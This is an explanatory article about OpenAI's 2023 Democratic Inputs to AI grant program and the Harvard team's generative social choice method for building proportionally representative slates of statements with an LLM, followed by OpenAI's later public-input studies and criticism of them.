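# Manuel Wüthrich's team in OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program

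## The 2023 grant program and the team

Democratic Inputs to AI was a grant program of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit organization gave ten teams $100,000 each to build and test ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. Manuel Wüthrich belonged to one of these teams, a group of computer scientists, most of them at Harvard University. Their method, generative social choice, turns many free-text opinions into a slate, a short list of statements that represents the people behind those opinions in proportion to their numbers. It combines social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, with a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can write and predict how a text continues.

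### The call

OpenAI announced the program on May 25, 2023, with $1 million for ten equal grants, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI offers $100,000 grants for ideas on AI governance* (2023). Journalist Billy Perrigo's account of the program, *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, begins a few weeks earlier, when Colin Megill, a co-founder of the online discussion platform Polis, met with seven OpenAI staff in San Francisco. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who became the first-named author of the call for applications, was one of the seven.

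In that call, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), Zaremba and six colleagues argued that the law leaves many questions about AI behavior open. No statute settles when a chatbot should criticize a controversial public figure, or whether its default persona should resemble the median person in the world, in the user's country or in some narrower group. "No single individual, company, or even country should dictate these decisions," they wrote.

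Teddy Lee, a product manager who helped run the program, gave several of OpenAI's other reasons for it in an April 2024 talk, OpenAI's *Collective Alignment*. He doubted that any small group could be trusted to always choose well for everyone else. He also expected public input to keep models from behaving in ways that would provoke legislators, and he thought models that fit local languages and values would attract more paying customers. A VentureBeat reporter who interviewed Lee in January 2024 for *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR* openly asked whether the effort was a publicity stunt, but ended by applauding the attempt.

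OpenAI used "democratic process" to mean one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and then decide by transparent means. The method of decision could be majority voting, elected representatives, a randomly drawn jury or something new. The staff warned that such a process could leave out minorities or even majorities, that interest groups could manipulate it, that participants might know too little, and that it might amount to "participation washing", a show of consultation. They described the grants as a complement to government regulation, not a replacement for it.

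Applicants had to explain how they would measure the quality of their process, keep out trolls and fake accounts, recruit people from diverse backgrounds, moderate fairly, and produce results that someone could act on. OpenAI also asked for processes that gave smaller groups a chance to influence matters of great concern to them, could run online at large scale, and were easy to understand and trust. A proof of fair representation clearly addresses the concern about minority opinions, and an LLM that can process thousands of comments helps with scale. Making the process understandable is harder. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), the team's own paper, Fish, Gölz and colleagues call the lack of transparency in any process that uses LLMs perhaps their biggest challenge.

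Applications closed on June 24, and OpenAI planned to choose the winners by July 14. Each team had to publish a report by October 20, fourteen weeks later. Teams also had to build a working prototype, engage at least 500 participants, and release their code under an open-source license. OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding, "at least for now".

OpenAI offered eight policy questions and allowed teams to write their own. It preferred questions to which a plain yes or no would be a poor answer. One of the eight was "In which cases, if any, should AI assistants offer emotional support to individuals?" Wüthrich and colleagues chose the first question on the list, about how far "personalization of AI assistants like ChatGPT" should go and where its boundaries should lie. All eight concerned the behavior of models, because OpenAI could then directly compare a model adjusted to the public's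 recommendation with an unadjusted one. The staff said openly that they cared less about the answers than about better methods of getting them, which suited Wüthrich's team because its main product was a theory.

### Ten projects out of a thousand

OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries and accepted about one in a hundred. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), far more than ten teams were qualified, and a joint committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the final ten for their range of backgrounds and approaches. The teams' members came from 12 countries and from fields including law, journalism, peace-building and machine learning. OpenAI gave the teams hands-on support and asked them to document their work in a common format so that they could borrow parts of each other's processes. In September,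 the teams presented their work to each other, OpenAI staff and outside researchers at a Demo Day.

The repository in which OpenAI (2023) collected the teams' code and reports covers these ten projects:

| Project | What the team set out to do |
|---|---|
| Case Law for AI Policy | Collect example requests to AI systems, with judgments on them from experts and laypeople, and derive policy from the cases |
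| Collective Dialogues for Democratic Policy Development | Hold large online dialogues and draft policies that find support across the population |
| Deliberation at Scale | Bring people together in small video calls with an AI facilitator |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Have a chatbot ask people about their values, then link the values in a "moral graph" for use in training models |
| Aligned | Develop guidelines for AI models with live mass participation and an algorithm in the style of Twitter's Community Notes |
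| Generative Social Choice | Condense many free-text opinions into a slate with a mathematical guarantee of fair representation |
| Inclusive.AI | Give underserved groups more say through voting schemes such as quadratic voting, in which four tokens buy only two votes |
| Making AI Transparent and Accountable | Link online and offline discussions of polarizing topics; a project of Rappler, the Philippine news organization |
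| Ubuntu-AI | Pay African artists for the designs and knowledge they contribute to AI training |
| Bridging the Recursive Public | Adapt the consultation method of vTaiwan, a Taiwanese civic project, together with the British think tank Chatham House |

Most of these teams were building places for people to talk or ways to reach people technology companies seldom hear from. OpenAI's recording of the Demo Day, *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), includes a speaker who appears to have come from Wüthrich's team. The speaker sorted the grantees by whether they worked on cases, on representation and participation, or on aggregation, which means turning many opinions into a collective result. The speaker put the team in the aggregation group and said it would gladly work with others on who should take part and which cases to discuss. Fish and colleagues' paper reflects this division of labor. It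 uses "democratic process" to mean an algorithm that returns a slate, which is much narrower than OpenAI's definition and leaves deliberation to others.

The team was also distinctive in wanting a theorem that would rule out certain unfair outcomes before anyone ran the process, for any population and any topic. Any of the ten teams could survey people afterwards and report how many approved of the outcome. Wüthrich and colleagues' theorem assumes that the LLM correctly performs the tasks they assign to it, which has to be tested by experiment.

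### The team

OpenAI lists six team members in the repository: Sara Fish, Paul Gölz, Ariel Procaccia, Gili Rusak, Itai Shapira and Manuel Wüthrich. At the time of the Demo Day, Procaccia was a professor of computer science at Harvard, Wüthrich and Gölz were postdoctoral researchers, and Fish, Rusak and Shapira were PhD students. Gölz spent that fall at a mathematics institute in Berkeley and was about to take up a post at Cornell. The paper has a seventh author, David Parkes, who was also at Harvard. Its authors are listed alphabetically, so Wüthrich's place at the end doesn't indicate his share of the work. OpenAI and the US Office of Naval Research both helped fund the work. OpenAI thanked Procaccia in the acknowledgments of its May 2023 call.

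Wüthrich worked in robotics before he turned to voting. His biography at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he was a postdoctoral researcher, lists his earlier subjects as robotics, reinforcement learning and state estimation, which means working out the condition of a system from imperfect measurements. According to an online bibliography, *Manuel Wüthrich*, he worked on tracking objects with depth cameras in 2013 and on teaching robots to handle objects for most of the following decade. *TriFinger* (Wuthrich, Widmaier and colleagues, 2021), a typical example, presents an open-source robot platform meant to make experiments in dexterous manipulation much cheaper. He then joined Harvard's economics and computer science group, with a stated interest in how groups make decisions and in the social effects of machine learning.

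His new field is perhaps closer to his old one than it looks. His first paper on voting is still largely about estimating something from scattered and noisy data, but the data are now people's votes.

### The problem of incomplete votes

The OpenAI project built on *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022), which Procaccia and Wüthrich co-wrote. The paper starts from a weakness in platforms such as Polis, where participants submit short comments and vote to agree or disagree with the comments of others. The platform displays the comments with the most support. If 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, every comment displayed may come from the first set, leaving nearly half the participants unrepresented. Polis also clusters like-minded people and shows what distinguishes each cluster, but this procedure does not guarantee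 representation.

Halpern and colleagues treated the comments as candidates, each "agree" as an approval vote, and the list as a committee, which let them use a fairness condition from voting theory called justified representation. If *n* people take part and the list has *k* places, any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all agree with the same comment is large enough to claim a place. Justified representation requires that at least one member of every such group agree with something on the list. With 1,000 participants and five places, the threshold is 200 people. The condition is weak because one satisfied member per group is enough, and the paper also covers a stronger version in which larger groups with more in common can claim more places.

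One known way to meet both conditions is to score each possible list and choose the one with the highest score. Each participant adds 1 to a list's score for the first comment they agree with, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on, and the total is divided by the number of participants. In the 51–49 split with five places, five comments from the majority's set score 0.51 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 1.16, while three from the majority and two from the minority score 0.51 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) + 0.49 × (1 + 1/2), or 1.67. Each additional comment a participant agrees with adds less to the score, so the highest-scoring list divides the places between the groups.

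Choosing a fair list is hard because nobody votes on every comment. In the Polis discussion of ride-sharing rules in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments, and the average participant voted on fewer than 11 of them. It matters a lot which comments each person sees together. If a list has room for two comments, half the participants agree only with comment A, and the other half agree with both B and C, then all three have 50% support, but a fair list has to include A. A platform that never shows two of them to the same person cannot tell them apart, and 197 comments make 19,306 pairs. The problem is harder for longer lists. Halpern and colleagues proved that if the platform decides in advance which comments to show, then for some list lengths the number of queries it needs grows at least with the eleventh power of the number of comments, so doubling the comments would multiply the queries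 by about 2,000.

Their solution was to let earlier votes determine which comments later participants see. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary list and shows new participants the listed comments alongside some unlisted ones. It finds the unlisted comment that would raise the score most, swaps it for the listed comment whose removal would lower the score least, and repeats. It stops when no addition could raise the score by at least 1/*k*, at which point the fairness conditions provably hold. The number of queries now grows only slightly faster than the number of comments. It still grows with the sixth power of the list's length, which is steep in theory, but in tests on data from Polis and Reddit, the algorithm found approximately fair lists using few voters, each of whom saw a small fraction of the comments.

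But such a list contains only comments that participants wrote. Classical social choice theory has the same limit, because it works with a small set of options fixed beforehand. Fish and colleagues give the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum. Voters could choose the status quo or a clean break with the European Union, but an intermediate arrangement could not win no matter how many people preferred it. An LLM can write the missing option. It can also use what a person has said in their own words to estimate how they would regard a statement they have never seen, so participants don't have to vote on each new statement.

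This makes the fairness condition far more demanding. On Polis, a neglected group has a complaint only if someone has already submitted a comment that unites it. At Demo Day, Gölz credited Wüthrich and Procaccia with being among the first to connect justified representation with the choice of statements, and said the team wanted the guarantee to hold against every statement anyone could write. The resulting paper appeared at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation in 2024, and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) lists it as forthcoming in the *Journal of the ACM*.

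## How the method chooses statements that represent many opinions

Generative social choice uses an LLM to write options that nobody proposed and to estimate how people would rate them, neither of which ordinary voting can do with an open question. In the first version of their paper, from September 2023, Fish and colleagues acknowledged that LLMs and social choice theory are an unusual combination. Social choice theorists want proofs, and nobody can prove much about what an LLM will write.

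The team therefore divided the work into two parts. They first assumed that the LLM is an oracle that answers a few precisely defined questions perfectly, and proved what a process using those answers guarantees. They left the accuracy of a real LLM's answers to experiments, separate from the proofs. They call the theorems "future-proof" because a better LLM makes the assumption more accurate without changing the mathematics. This is fair, but an LLM can improve in general and still be poor at predicting what people with unusual views would say.

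### The two queries

The discriminative query takes one person and one statement and returns the rating the person would give it. The generative query takes a group of people and a number *r*, and returns the statement whose *r*-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible. The LLM therefore searches for a statement that some *r* members would all rate highly, regardless of how the others would rate it.

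Suppose the group has 100 members, *r* is 20 and ratings run from 0 to 4. A statement that 20 people rate 4 and 80 people rate 0 then beats a statement that everyone rates 3. Here the team deliberately departed from work that had inspired it, in which Bakker and colleagues trained an LLM to write a single consensus statement for a small group. The team wanted several statements that could contradict each other, each a good fit for the people it represents.

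### Balanced justified representation

The fairness condition, balanced justified representation (BJR), is about whether it is possible to match people to statements in a fair way. Take *n* people and a slate with *k* places, where the same statement may fill more than one place. The slate satisfies BJR if there is some way to match each person to one statement on it so that:

- each place on the slate gets an equal share of the people, *n*/*k*, rounded up or down where necessary; and
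- there is no group of at least *n*/*k* people, no possible statement and no rating level *θ* such that everyone in the group would rate that statement at *θ* or higher, while everyone in the group rates their own matched statement below *θ*.

The equal shares prevent a small group from taking up most of the slate. Suppose three people are choosing a slate of three statements. Two people like only A and A′, and the third likes only B and B′. The slate A, B, B′ satisfies ordinary justified representation because everyone likes something on it, but it gives two-thirds of the places to one-third of the people. Under BJR, each statement is assigned exactly one person, so one of the two people who like A is assigned B or B′, which they don't like, and has a valid complaint.

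Stronger conditions from voting theory also rule out that slate, but they add up each person's ratings for everything on the slate, which the team thought was wrong for opinions. For example, suppose two people need a slate of two statements. Each person has a statement that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and both rate two compromise statements 2. Adding up the ratings favors the compromises, because each person's total is 4 rather than 3. BJR requires the two specific statements, on the view that a person wants one statement that captures their opinion well.

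The common level *θ* matters because of a problem with a simpler rule, which would let a group complain whenever all its members preferred some other statement. Sometimes no slate can pass that test. Suppose six people form two trios and share three places, and each trio cares only about its own three statements, A, B and C. In each trio, the first member rates A at 2 and C at 1, the second rates B at 2 and A at 1, and the third rates C at 2 and B at 1. At least one trio gets no more than one of its statements. If that statement is A, the second and third members would both prefer B, and two people are enough for a complaint. The same problem arises if it is B or C. With a common level, the complaint fails because the third member rates B only 1 and the second already has a statement they rate 1.

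In the September 2023 version, people either approved or disapproved of statements, and the team tried one process for justified representation and another for a stronger condition. The second process tended to produce slates full of near-identical statements, even though the team had prompted the LLM to avoid repetition. The November 2023 version introduced graded ratings and BJR. The paper took up one page in the proceedings of the 2024 ACM conference. The *Journal of the ACM* published it as a 52-page article in 2026, according to Procaccia's publication list, *Working Papers*.

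### Process 1, step by step

The algorithm that achieves BJR, which the paper calls Process 1, is short:

1. Start with all *n* people and an empty slate.
2. Use the generative query, with *r* set to *n*/*k*, to find the best statement for some *n*/*k* of the people who remain.
3. Add the statement to the slate.
4. Use the discriminative query to find the *n*/*k* remaining people who rate the statement highest, match them to it and remove them.
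5. Repeat until the slate is full.

When *n*/*k* is not a whole number, early rounds remove one more person than later rounds. For 100 people and five statements, the process needs five generative queries and at most 300 discriminative ones.

Suppose the method has to choose two statements to represent six people, so each statement has to represent three people. For simplicity, assume that the only possible statements are P, T and a vague V.

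| Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Person 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| V | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the first round, the generative query compares the statements' third-highest ratings: 4 for P, 3 for T and 2 for V. P wins, and the process removes persons 1, 2 and 3. Only three people remain, so the third-highest rating is now the lowest: 0 for P, 3 for T and 2 for V. T wins. With P and T on the slate, five people have a statement they rate 4, and person 4 has one they rate 3.

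The slate V, V offends nobody, but it violates BJR. Persons 1, 2 and 3 are a large enough group to deserve a place on the slate, and they all rate P at 4 but their matched statement, V, at 2. Persons 4, 5 and 6 have a similar complaint, since they all rate T at 3 or higher.

However, the slate P, P satisfies BJR. Persons 5 and 6 rate P at 1 and 0 and would much prefer T, but a complaint requires three people. Person 4 rated P and T equally and so cannot join them. BJR therefore permits a slate that leaves a third of the people with almost nothing, though Process 1 does better here than its guarantee requires.

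Larger groups can also get less than their fair share. Fish and colleagues give an example in which three of six people agree on two statements, enough to fill their share of a four-statement slate. But a slate can satisfy BJR with only one statement that any of the three like, and only two of them like it.

The proof that Process 1 always satisfies BJR is by contradiction. Suppose a group of at least *n*/*k* people would all rate some statement at *θ* or higher, but all rate their matched statements below *θ*. The process eventually removes everyone. At the start of the round that removes the first member of this group, the whole group is still present, so the generative query could return the statement they agree on. The statement it does return must be at least as good by the query's measure, so at least *n*/*k* of the remaining people rate it at *θ* or higher. The process removes the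 people who rate it highest, so the first member to leave must rate their matched statement at *θ* or higher, which contradicts the assumption.

This argument applies only to the first member of the group to leave. The process never adds or averages ratings, so the numbers on the scale don't matter as long as their order stays the same. But it does compare ratings between people, treating one person's 3 as equal to another's.

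### When the LLM cannot read everyone's opinion

Process 1 needs a generative query that covers everyone at once. An LLM may have to process hundreds of tokens (word fragments) for each person, and the standard GPT-4 of 2023 could process only about 8,000 at a time. Models that accepted more text struggled to use all of it well. Fish and colleagues therefore asked what happens if each generative query can cover only some of the people.

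If each query to the LLM covers too few people, no algorithm can guarantee BJR, however many queries it makes. The paper's Proposition 3 puts the limit at (*n*/*k*)(1 − 1/*k*) people per query, which is 16 for 100 people and five places. Suppose all 100 people love one popular statement, and for every possible group of 16 there is also a niche statement that only those 16 love. An LLM queried about 16 people can always return their niche statement, which is a perfect answer for them. Five niche statements please at most 80 people. At least 20 people are left without a statement they love, although they all love the popular one and 20 is just enough to deserve a place.

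Queries that cover *n*/*k* people are large enough in principle, but the obvious method is to try every possible group of that size, and 100 people can form about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of 20. The team's Theorem 5 shows that somewhat larger queries don't solve the problem. If each query covers an eighth of the people, an algorithm that guarantees BJR may need at least (2/*k*)*e*^(*n*/12*k*) queries. For a slate of ten, this is about 830 queries for 1,000 people, about 3.5 million for 2,000, and more than 10³⁵ for 10,000.

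The proof constructs a case in which many niche statements make the popular ones hard to find. With 1,000 people and ten places, it divides the people at random into five camps of about 200, each with a statement that the whole camp loves. Every set of 50 people also has its own niche statements. A query covering 125 people will usually include about 25 from each camp, so a niche statement that pleases 50 of them has more support within the query than any camp's statement. Ten niche statements please at most 500 people. At least 500 others remain across the five camps, so at least one camp has 100 or more people who like none of the chosen statements, and 100 people are enough for a place.

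Real opinions are unlikely to be like this, because that would require a separate statement for every arbitrary set of people. The team used the VC dimension, a concept from learning theory, to measure how complex opinions are. Here it is the size of the largest set of possible people such that, for every subset, there is a statement that its members rate at or above some level and the rest of the set rate below it. If people and statements were points in a three-dimensional space, with axes such as socially liberal to conservative, and people preferred statements closer to them, the VC dimension would be 4.

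When the VC dimension *d* is finite, the generative query can be run on random samples instead of the whole population. In each round, a modified process draws a random sample of people, sets aside those who already have a statement, and runs the generative query on the rest. It still makes discriminative queries about everyone who remains, but each involves only one person. According to Theorem 6, this process satisfies BJR with probability at least 1 − *δ* if the sample size is on the order of *k*⁴(*d* + log(*k*/*δ*)). This size does not depend on the number of people, so a national consultation would need no larger a sample than one in a big city.

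The required sample is still large, however. For five statements, a VC dimension of 4 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the formula gives about 12,000 people, multiplied by a constant that the paper doesn't specify. The theorem is encouraging for very large populations, but it has no practical use for a survey of 100 people.

### When the LLM makes mistakes

The main objection to all of these guarantees is that no LLM answers queries perfectly. It may fail to write a statement that would unite a neglected group, or misjudge who would like it. Fish and colleagues proposed a safeguard for important decisions. Participants would vote on the finished slate alongside statements that other participants had written, and the slate would be rejected if one of those statements exposed a violation of BJR. This works even if the LLM's output is badly corrupted, but it is weaker than the original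 guarantees because it checks the slate only against statements that people actually wrote.

Team members Fish and Procaccia addressed the objection mathematically with Niclas Boehmer of the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany. Their paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), allows for four kinds of error. A predicted rating may be wrong by up to *β*. The generative query may return a statement with only a fraction *γ* as many supporters as the best one, and those supporters may rate it up to *δ* lower. Finally, the LLM may consider only statements shorter than the length limit by a factor *μ*, because GPT-4o often used fewer words than allowed.

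Their algorithm starts at the highest rating level and looks for a statement that enough people rate that highly, moving down a level whenever it finds none. It doesn't need the size of the errors as an input. It guarantees a looser form of BJR, in which a group can be neglected only if it is smaller than 1/(*γμ*) times the usual size, or if at least one member rates their matched statement no more than 2*β* + *δ* below *θ*. The prediction error *β* counts twice because the LLM can underrate a good statement, so the algorithm misses it, and then overrate the worse one chosen instead.

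If predictions may be off by one level, *γ* and *μ* are both 0.8, and *δ* is zero, a group that would normally need 20 members needs 32, and the guarantee allows a gap of two levels, a large gap on a six-level scale. The authors proved that no algorithm can improve on 2*β* + *δ*, and that their factor for group size is close to the best possible when slates are long. In simulations with random errors, the slates were much fairer than the guarantee requires. When the authors made the errors more damaging, with ratings off by one level and *γ* and *μ* at 0.85, 68 of 100 slates still violated the exact condition.

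They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a word budget, so nobody has to decide in advance how many statements the slate should have. With 80 people and 160 words, each person in effect controls two words, so a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. If 90% of people share an opinion, it gets 90% of the words.

Boehmer and colleagues built a working version, PROSE, with GPT-4o and tested it on four sets of existing texts. Two sets each contained 80 patient reviews about birth control, a third contained 80 about a weight-loss drug, and the fourth contained suggestions from 41 people in a Polis discussion about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. They compared PROSE with four alternatives: two ways of asking GPT-4o directly for a proportional slate, a method that first sorted people into clusters, and a version with five statements of any length instead of a word budget.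 To look for violations, they checked each slate against 100 statements that PROSE had generated while running.

| Texts | Mean rating, PROSE | Mean rating, alternatives | Statements exposing a violation, PROSE | Statements exposing a violation, alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all scores equally common | 3.42 | 2.58–3.14 | 19% | 30–68% |
| Birth control, mostly extreme scores | 3.87 | 2.77–3.28 | 14% | 23–41% |
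| Weight-loss drug | 3.39 | 2.75–3.20 | 10% | 17–39% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 2.54–3.06 | 5% | 13–37% |

PROSE came first on every measure, and 14 of the 16 differences in mean rating were statistically significant at the 5% level. The five-statement version did worse even though its slates were two to three times as long, apparently because five statements could not cover the full range of opinion. But PROSE's slates were repetitive and still contained violations. One slate had separate statements that a pill "wreaks havoc on your body and emotions" and that it "wreaks havoc on emotions, skin, and weight". Short statements like these are chosen early at high rating levels and take supporters away from a longer statement that could have covered them all.

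A second GPT-4o prompt, rather than patients or residents, rated these slates on a scale from 1 to 6. The authors wrote this prompt separately so that PROSE would not rate its own slates. They checked it against the real votes of 51 Polis users, and for 84% of them it gave higher average ratings to comments the user had voted for than to comments the user had voted against. This is decent evidence that the prompt can distinguish agreement from disagreement, but predicting how well a statement captures someone's whole opinion is much harder.

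## OpenAI's January 2024 summary and its later use of public input

OpenAI published an account of the ten projects on January 16, 2024, about three months after the teams' reports were due. Tyna Eloundou and Teddy Lee, who wrote it, drew five lessons from the program and announced a new team to use public input.

### Five lessons

Many teams found that public opinion changed often, even from one day to the next. OpenAI concluded that a company might have to consult people repeatedly and also look for more basic values that change slowly. Eloundou and Lee named no team and gave no figures for this lesson, which makes it hard to assess. Surveys of different people on Monday and Tuesday will give somewhat different results even if nobody changes their mind.

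Most teams had difficulty recruiting people across the digital divide. Some found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more enthusiastic about how AI models behave, so an online sample could make the public look more satisfied than it is. Language was also an obstacle for Rappler's team, which held discussions in the Philippines, because speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper transcribed Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon poorly.

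The Collective Dialogues team found that polarized groups could agree on policies for AI assistants. Every guideline it produced with US participants had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans each, even on vaccine information. But each session also included a small group who thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and majority voting gave them outcomes they strongly disliked. Breaking down support by party does not reveal such a minority if its members belong to all three groups. A policy with 72% support can have 28% of people against it, which is more than enough for a place on a five-statement slate if they agree on what they want instead.

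OpenAI cited Wüthrich's team under its lesson about the tension between reaching consensus and representing diverse opinions. It credited the team with a method that "highlights a few key positions", shows the range of opinion and finds some common ground. The claim about common ground is a little generous, because balanced justified representation (BJR) allows a slate of statements that contradict each other.

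The last lesson concerned AI's role in policymaking, which made some participants nervous. They wanted to know when and how a process used AI. The Collective Dialogues team found that people still considered a process trustworthy if it combined AI with other steps, such as a final vote or experts editing the AI's draft. That team and Deliberation at Scale both found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI.

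Wüthrich and colleagues tried out their own method in a pilot that could not test most of these lessons. They ran it online over two days with people in the United States, so it couldn't show whether the method works for people who are hard to reach or speak other languages. One group's opinions produced the slate and a new group rated it, which is a good way to check representation but doesn't track how anyone's opinion changes over time. Participants didn't deliberate with each other, so the team couldn't observe whether deliberation made them more hopeful.

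### The Collective Alignment team

OpenAI promised that its new Collective Alignment team would build a system for collecting public input and encoding it in the company's models. The company also promised to keep working with the grantees and to run pilots that used their prototypes to steer models. In January 2024 the team had two members, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Lee said the team might use Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project co-founded by OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, to make sure only humans could vote. Eloundou told VentureBeat that the team had also contacted social scientists involved in citizens' assemblies.

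In his April 2024 talk for OpenAI, Lee said the team was incorporating "a number of the grant prototypes" into the development and deployment of models. He described five of the ten projects, but not generative social choice. Moats and Ganguly (2024) reported in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* that OpenAI later involved members of the Case Law and Collective Dialogues teams, and possibly others.

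By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. The results influenced some changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, according to the company's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

### The August 2025 study

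In August 2025, OpenAI reported its first attempt at the whole process, from collecting opinions to changing the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, and explained their choices. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to an LLM and had it rank the same responses.

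On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because OpenAI chose the prompts, required participants to read English, and had already trained the ranker on human preference data. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

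OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In one, an LLM looked for patterns, suggested changes, and kept those that brought the ranker into closer agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals by hand. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this. But a researcher couldn't read every response if there were many more participants.

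OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals. According to a summary on the website LLMBase, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support from participants, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI put off that proposal.

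OpenAI had a good reason to be cautious about tailored political content. Participants compared possible responses to individual prompts, and those comparisons can't show what would happen if a campaign sent millions of tailored messages. However, OpenAI did not check its final proposals with participants, so they had no chance to answer this argument or correct any misreading of what they wanted.

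### The CoVal dataset

The same participants had also explained what they thought a good response should do. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published this material as a dataset in *CoVal* in January 2026. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add criteria of their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

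CoVal-full keeps criteria that conflict with each other. CoVal-core is a shorter version made with an LLM and human review. The procedure rewords every criterion as something to do, merges those that repeat the same idea, and selects up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the result often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives among the participants.

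To test the criteria, they had 982 people, about 300 of whom had not taken part before, rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses had different CoVal scores, people preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the group's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. This gap is expected when people disagree, since a score can predict the average well and still be wrong about many individuals.

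Neither the August 2025 study nor CoVal credits a grant team. Eloundou worked on both and on the January 2024 post, so some of what OpenAI learned from the program may well have carried over. Like the Case Law project, CoVal collected judgments about specific requests instead of general principles. But OpenAI used no rule for proportional representation in either.

### Participation without power

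Moats and Ganguly question whether the program was democratic. They studied OpenAI's call and the ten reports, and contacted members of six teams, exchanging emails with someone from the generative social choice team. They quote Marci Harris of the civic technology organization POPVOX, who argued that a process cannot be democratic unless it is binding, and that without something at stake it is only "market research". The grantees they spoke to were mostly happy with the program and said OpenAI had not tried to steer their work. But many had the impression that OpenAI wasn't very interested in the results, and some suspected it already had a plan.

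OpenAI's later practice supports much of this criticism. The public did influence the Model Spec, but the company chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to accept. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes collective alignment as a way to gather public feedback. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. BJR's mathematical guarantee about the slate wouldn't change this, because it places no obligation on whoever receives the slate.

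Moats and Ganguly also think most of the projects shared six assumptions: that participation has to work at large scale, concern one general-purpose model, take one form for everybody, produce abstract principles, reach consensus and involve a representative sample. They worry that larger groups will continue to drown out small ones. Generative social choice partly addresses this. A slate doesn't need consensus, and a large enough minority can claim a place on it, although groups below the threshold still have no guarantee of one.

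Their own small experiment illustrates a different problem. They invited teachers in Kolkata, India, to try writing quiz questions with ChatGPT, expecting them to find the questions too Western. The teachers didn't mind, but one worried that if teachers across the country got similar questions from ChatGPT, students would learn to predict them. The researchers hadn't thought of this. Wüthrich and colleagues' method accepts free text, so it could include such a concern on a slate, but only if the survey question gave people a reason to mention it.

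### Dominant views and proportional places

CoVal-core and a BJR slate both condense many opinions into a short list, but they can treat the same minority very differently. Suppose 100 people rate criteria for one prompt. Eighty of them rate six distinct criteria at 8, and the other 20 rate all six at −2, so each criterion averages 6. The 20 favor another criterion, which they rate at 10 and everyone else rates at 0, so it averages 2. CoVal-core would include four of the majority's criteria, and if it had room for a fifth, that would also be one of the majority's.

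Those 20 people are just enough to deserve a statement on a slate of five. BJR guarantees a good match for only one of them, but this rules out a slate that represents none of the 20.

However, CoVal-core leaves things out for a good reason, which is that its criteria describe a single response and so have to be compatible. For a question about whether universal basic income would help the US economy, CoVal-full includes one criterion for presenting arguments on both sides and another for taking a clear, one-sided stance. No response can satisfy both, and CoVal-core keeps the first.

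A slate of five statements avoids this choice by including conflicting views, but a model still has to give one answer. OpenAI defines a default as the model's "best guess" at how to behave when neither the user nor the developer has stated a preference. A fair slate doesn't determine what that guess should be.

### One default or several

One solution is to have several defaults, each reflecting a different perspective and set of values, which OpenAI raised as a possibility for future work in August 2025. Slates would suit this because the method already matches each participant to a statement. Multiple defaults would work best for choices that mainly affect the user, such as how much an assistant should remember about them. They wouldn't work for tailored political persuasion, because someone who chose a strict default could still receive messages written by someone who chose a permissive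 one. New users would also need a default before choosing another.

A company could also give the slate to people drafting a single rule. Moats and Ganguly describe how vTaiwan uses statements from online consultation as a starting point for in-person negotiation. Drafting from the slate is probably the easiest option to adopt, but the guarantee of fair representation applies only to the slate, so the drafters could read all five statements and then follow one. If the company published the slate and explained what it had done with each statement, outsiders could at least see which groups had lost out.

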